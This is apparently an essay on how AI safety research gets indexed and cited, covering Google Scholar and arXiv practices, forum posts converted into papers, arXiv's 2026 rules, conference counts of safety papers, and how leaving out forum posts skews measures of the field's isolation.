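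The writer Gwern Branwen got a personal website listed in Google Scholar by adding hidden labels to each page for its title, author and date. The Effective Altruism Forum had no such labels when its users discussed the problem. At the time, a search found only about 48 of its pages in Google Scholar, some under the wrong titles. Google Scholar has no fixed schedule for listing web pages, but a search engine specialist guessed that more would appear one to three months after the forum added labels.

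Some posts were probably indexed because academic papers had already cited them. In that case a post needs a citation before people can easily find it, which favours posts that are already well known. Indexing also affects literature reviews. A former research consultant who prepared evidence summaries for government and industry said those summaries almost always left out anything that Google Scholar and similar indexes didn't list.

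arXiv is more predictable. According to its *Submission Guidelines*, a paper submitted by 14:00 US Eastern time generally goes online at 20:00, although moderation can delay it. *Availability of submissions*, another arXiv help page, explains that a paper gets its permanent identifier only when arXiv announces it, and that the identifier can't be back-dated. An old post therefore looks new when it reaches arXiv. Joe Carlsmith's report on the danger of power-seeking AI arrived there more than a year after its first publication, so a study that relied on arXiv dates would place its ideas too late.

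### Rewriting a post for arXiv

In 2022 some forum members argued that many more posts should go on arXiv, where outsiders could find and cite them. Most posts would have needed a lot of work first, though one member said that preparing a post could be as easy as making a PDF and might take less than an hour.

Issa Rice wrote a post for the Alignment Forum about why people work on agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal agent would reason and act. Rice guessed that writing it had taken less than 20 hours, not counting earlier reading and thought. Turning it into a paper took Rice 89 hours and David Manheim another 20 to 60.

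Much of that time went into extra text, figures and citations, which Manheim thought improved the paper. Manheim saw no such benefit in a more scholarly style or in struggling with margins and diagrams in LaTeX, the typesetting system that most arXiv authors use. The added citations matter for measuring isolation because they gave the same argument a reference list that databases could read. If many authors add references only when they convert a post into a paper, a study of papers will overstate how much outside work the original posts acknowledged.

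Posts converted into papers vary in how often they are cited. Manheim had also expanded a post by Scott Garrabrant on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim for it. The resulting paper got seven citations in its first year and about 50 more by 2022. Rice's paper and another that Manheim had put on arXiv the year before still had none in Google's records.

Some authors converted their forum posts for submission to arXiv and were still rejected. Neel Nanda submitted a PDF of a post on "grokking", in which a neural network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. arXiv rejected it as a "blog post". Nanda then paid someone about $200 to put it into LaTeX, but arXiv rejected that version too, without explanation. arXiv also rejected a PDF of a long series of posts on brain-like AI. Its author suspected that the reason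 was the layout, the casual tone with its funny pictures, or the unusual mix of subjects.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, defended a high bar for arXiv. His rule of thumb was that a blog post that took less than 300 hours of work probably didn't belong there, and that papers should follow the format of the main conferences. arXiv seems to have accepted Rice's conversion after about half that much work, including the original writing. Manheim had never had a paper rejected as unscientific, and thought popular alignment posts would usually be safe from rejection. These cases are too few to show how often arXiv rejects forum work, but Nanda's experience shows that good research and correct formatting were not always enough.

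### arXiv's rules in 2026

Several rules have become stricter since that discussion.

- Since 21 January 2026, an email address at a university or similar institution no longer qualifies a first-time author to submit, as arXiv's *latest news* page announced. New authors need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field.
- Since 1 October 2026, each author may make two new submissions in a calendar month and have at most three active at once. Boboris describes the new limit as a stopgap while arXiv works out what to do about papers written with AI.
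- Computer science reviews and position papers must pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them, according to arXiv's notice *Attention Authors* (2025).
- arXiv's *Policies for specific content types* lists opinion pieces, proposals for future research and very short work among the things it typically refuses.

The peer review rule for position papers is probably the biggest obstacle to getting conceptual forum posts onto arXiv. 404 Media describes position papers as the academic equivalent of opinion pieces, and many posts about how AI might go wrong, or what researchers should do about it, would fit that description. In 2022 Hendrycks advised authors to put conceptual pieces in arXiv's computers and society section, but that section is part of computer science, so the rule now applies there too. Authors who used the forums to avoid conferences may now need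 a conference to accept their work before it can go on arXiv.

Forum debates are also hard to move to arXiv. It accepts short comments on other papers, but with rare exceptions only if the original is on arXiv too. Someone responding to a LessWrong post would normally have to write a full paper to get the response onto arXiv.

Some people in the 2022 discussion suggested paying someone to convert and submit the best posts. arXiv expects authors to submit their own work and accepts submissions from others only under limited conditions, but a helper could still do the formatting. Language models could now do much of that too, so the 89 hours may be out of date. Authors would have to check the result carefully, because since July 2026 they have risked a year's suspension for submitting unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist (CERN Courier, 2026).

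Together these rules make an experimental post more likely than an essay to become a citable paper. Citation data will therefore tend to underrepresent the more speculative part of safety research, which is the part critics most often call isolated.

### Company pages

Company websites create a similar gap, though the work on them is better known. Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research on a site called the Transformer Circuits Thread and has put only some of it on arXiv. Its influential 2023 results on sparse autoencoders appeared on the site but not on arXiv. The site's pages look much like papers and include reference lists, which may make academics more comfortable citing them than forum posts.

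*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites at least four pages from Anthropic's alignment website, a post on Redwood Research's blog and a short note from the forums. A database that matched references only by DOI would probably miss all of these but keep many of the paper's references to conference work. The paper also cites a 1962 RAND Corporation research memorandum, so researchers were citing institutions' own publications long before AI companies had websites.

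When a paper is published in two places, a database can undercount its citations. This will happen to Anthropic's induction heads paper if the database holds only the preprint or doesn't combine it with the company page.

### Why researchers skip conferences

Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine learning conferences. Transformer lists the three reasons they tended to give: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

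If the first reason is common, it is direct evidence of isolation, since these researchers don't see outsiders as part of their audience. Manheim replied that insiders can easily believe they are making progress when peer reviewers would quickly show that their work duplicated something they hadn't read. Another commenter said that forum discussions of "semiotic physics", which applies the mathematics of complex systems to language models, went on as though nobody had tried this before.

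A researcher who worked between neuroscience and AI safety argued that journals are not needed to reach outsiders. The researcher had published no peer-reviewed neuroscience but often talked to neuroscientists about their work, and believed that far more of them knew the ideas as a result. Some authors said the researcher might be the first person, apart from collaborators and referees, to read their paper closely. Manheim accepted the example but thought few people were so proactive, and that newcomers without a PhD would struggle to be taken seriously without a publication record.

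Manheim suggested that people with experience writing papers could teach those who don't know how, and that everyone should publish formally at least once. Manheim recommended starting with arXiv, which offers many of the benefits without the burden of peer review, though with less feedback.

The argument about time is harder to settle. The same neuroscience-minded researcher thought that aiming for a conference could cut some people's useful work by half or more, especially if it changed which projects they chose. Manheim answered that publishing is a public good. The author spends the time but most of the benefit goes to other people, so authors who consider only their own interests will publish too little. Each argument could be right for some projects, and neither person gave any measurements.

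Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that researchers who don't publish formally avoid competition, because anyone interested in their topic has to come and talk to them. Commenters objected that anyone can read a free forum post, and that authors who post informally are more likely to have their ideas taken without credit. Krueger replied that people may benefit from a lack of competition without intending it. One of the commenters still agreed that more forum authors should publish academically. The commenter wrote that safety researchers had planned to do the research first and tell the world later, but had now run out of time.

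*You should go to ML conferences*, another forum post, disputes the idea that conferences have little to offer. Its author judged about a third of the best paper award winners at one ICML to be relevant to safety or alignment. The author also thought that conferences had even more irrelevant material to sift through than LessWrong, but that a reader could learn more from them overall.

### Which safety papers reach conferences

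Conference programmes support the view that safety has become an ordinary subject. A 2026 project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and by NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classed 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety.

| Year | Safety papers | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
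| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The figure for 2025 is close to the 6.4% that Silva found at ten conferences. The agreement is reassuring, but both studies used language models to judge abstracts and could share the same errors.

The project also searched the full texts for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text (16%) did. Nine papers are too few to give a reliable starting point, but the 2026 share is also below the 26% for the whole period (about 600 of 2,300 papers). The project estimated that it missed about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for this would raise the 2026 share only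 to about 17%.

Most safety papers at these conferences now seem to come from people outside the network of organisations and funders that Transformer describes. This could be because mainstream researchers have taken up safety problems, or because the classifier counts work as safety research that its authors wouldn't describe that way, particularly in interpretability.

The papers are spread very unevenly across subjects. Interpretability had 657, alignment training 457 and adversarial robustness 298, together 61% of the total. There were nine papers on control, five on model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait in order to study it) and two on AI welfare. The classifier gave each paper only one subject, so a few more papers on these three may be under other headings. Even so, a citation study of conference papers would mostly cover the subjects that safety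 shares with mainstream machine learning, with almost no data on several others.

### The gap between foundations and applied work

Conference data largely misses some subjects, such as foundational research. Kirchner and colleagues collected alignment research from the Alignment Forum, arXiv and other sources, and grouped it by the wording of titles and abstracts. One of their five groups, "alignment foundations", consisted of attempts to formalize the basic concepts of alignment. This group contained most of the field's seminal work, but relatively few people contributed to it, and they published mostly on the Alignment Forum. Their work was largely disconnected from applied research on AI agents and language models.

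Part of this gap came from missing records. The collection was based on a bibliography from early 2020 and lacked many later arXiv papers. The researchers used a classifier to find more of them, and adding these filled some of the space between foundational work and research on agents.

The remaining gap was in wording, which may exaggerate the separation because forum posts and arXiv papers differ in style and format. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged that formatting could affect the map. Their data is also from 2022, before most of the growth at conferences. Still, it suggests that some of the isolation people complain about may be between theorists and experimenters within safety research.

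### How missing posts change the rates

Leaving out forum posts probably makes safety research look more open than it is. Suppose the invented corpus of 1,000 papers also has 200 forum posts about safety. The 80 safety papers cite these posts 240 times, and the other 920 papers cite them 46 times. The posts link 1,200 times to one another, 400 times to safety papers and 400 times to other papers.

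| | Papers only | With papers' references to posts | With the posts' own links too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations within safety | 720 | 960 | 2,560 |
| Outgoing rate | 70% | 64% | 45% |
| Incoming rate | 53% | 48% | 25% |

When forum posts count as safety research, at most half of the field's references go to outside work, and at most half of its citations come from outside. Counting only papers would put both shares above half.

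It is fairly certain that leaving out forum posts raises the incoming rate, because the rate rises whenever outsiders supply a smaller share of the missing citations than of the recorded ones. In the example, they supply 46 of the 1,886 missing citations, or 2%. In practice, outsiders would have to cite forum posts very often for the omission to lower the rate.

Leaving out the posts could make the outgoing rate too high or too low, depending on what they link to. If 1,700 of their 2,000 links went to mainstream papers, 200 to other posts and 100 to safety papers, the full outgoing rate would be 73%, and leaving out the posts would make safety research look slightly less open. Complaints that forum authors ignore outside literature suggest that most of their links stay inside the field, but there seems to be no published count.

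Posts also complicate the comparison with the size baseline. In the example, 3.0% of other papers' references are to safety papers, and including references to posts raises this only to 3.2%. But if each post counts as a publication, safety's share of all publications rises from 8% to 23%, and outsiders cite it at 0.14 times the baseline instead of 0.375. That would exaggerate the neglect, since most posts contain much less work than a paper. It would be better to base the comparison on papers alone and report citations to posts separately.

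Kirchner and colleagues released their dataset and the code they used to collect it. Someone could use the code to gather newer posts, extract their links and sort the destinations into forum posts, safety papers and other research. This would show whether the outgoing rate is too high or too low.
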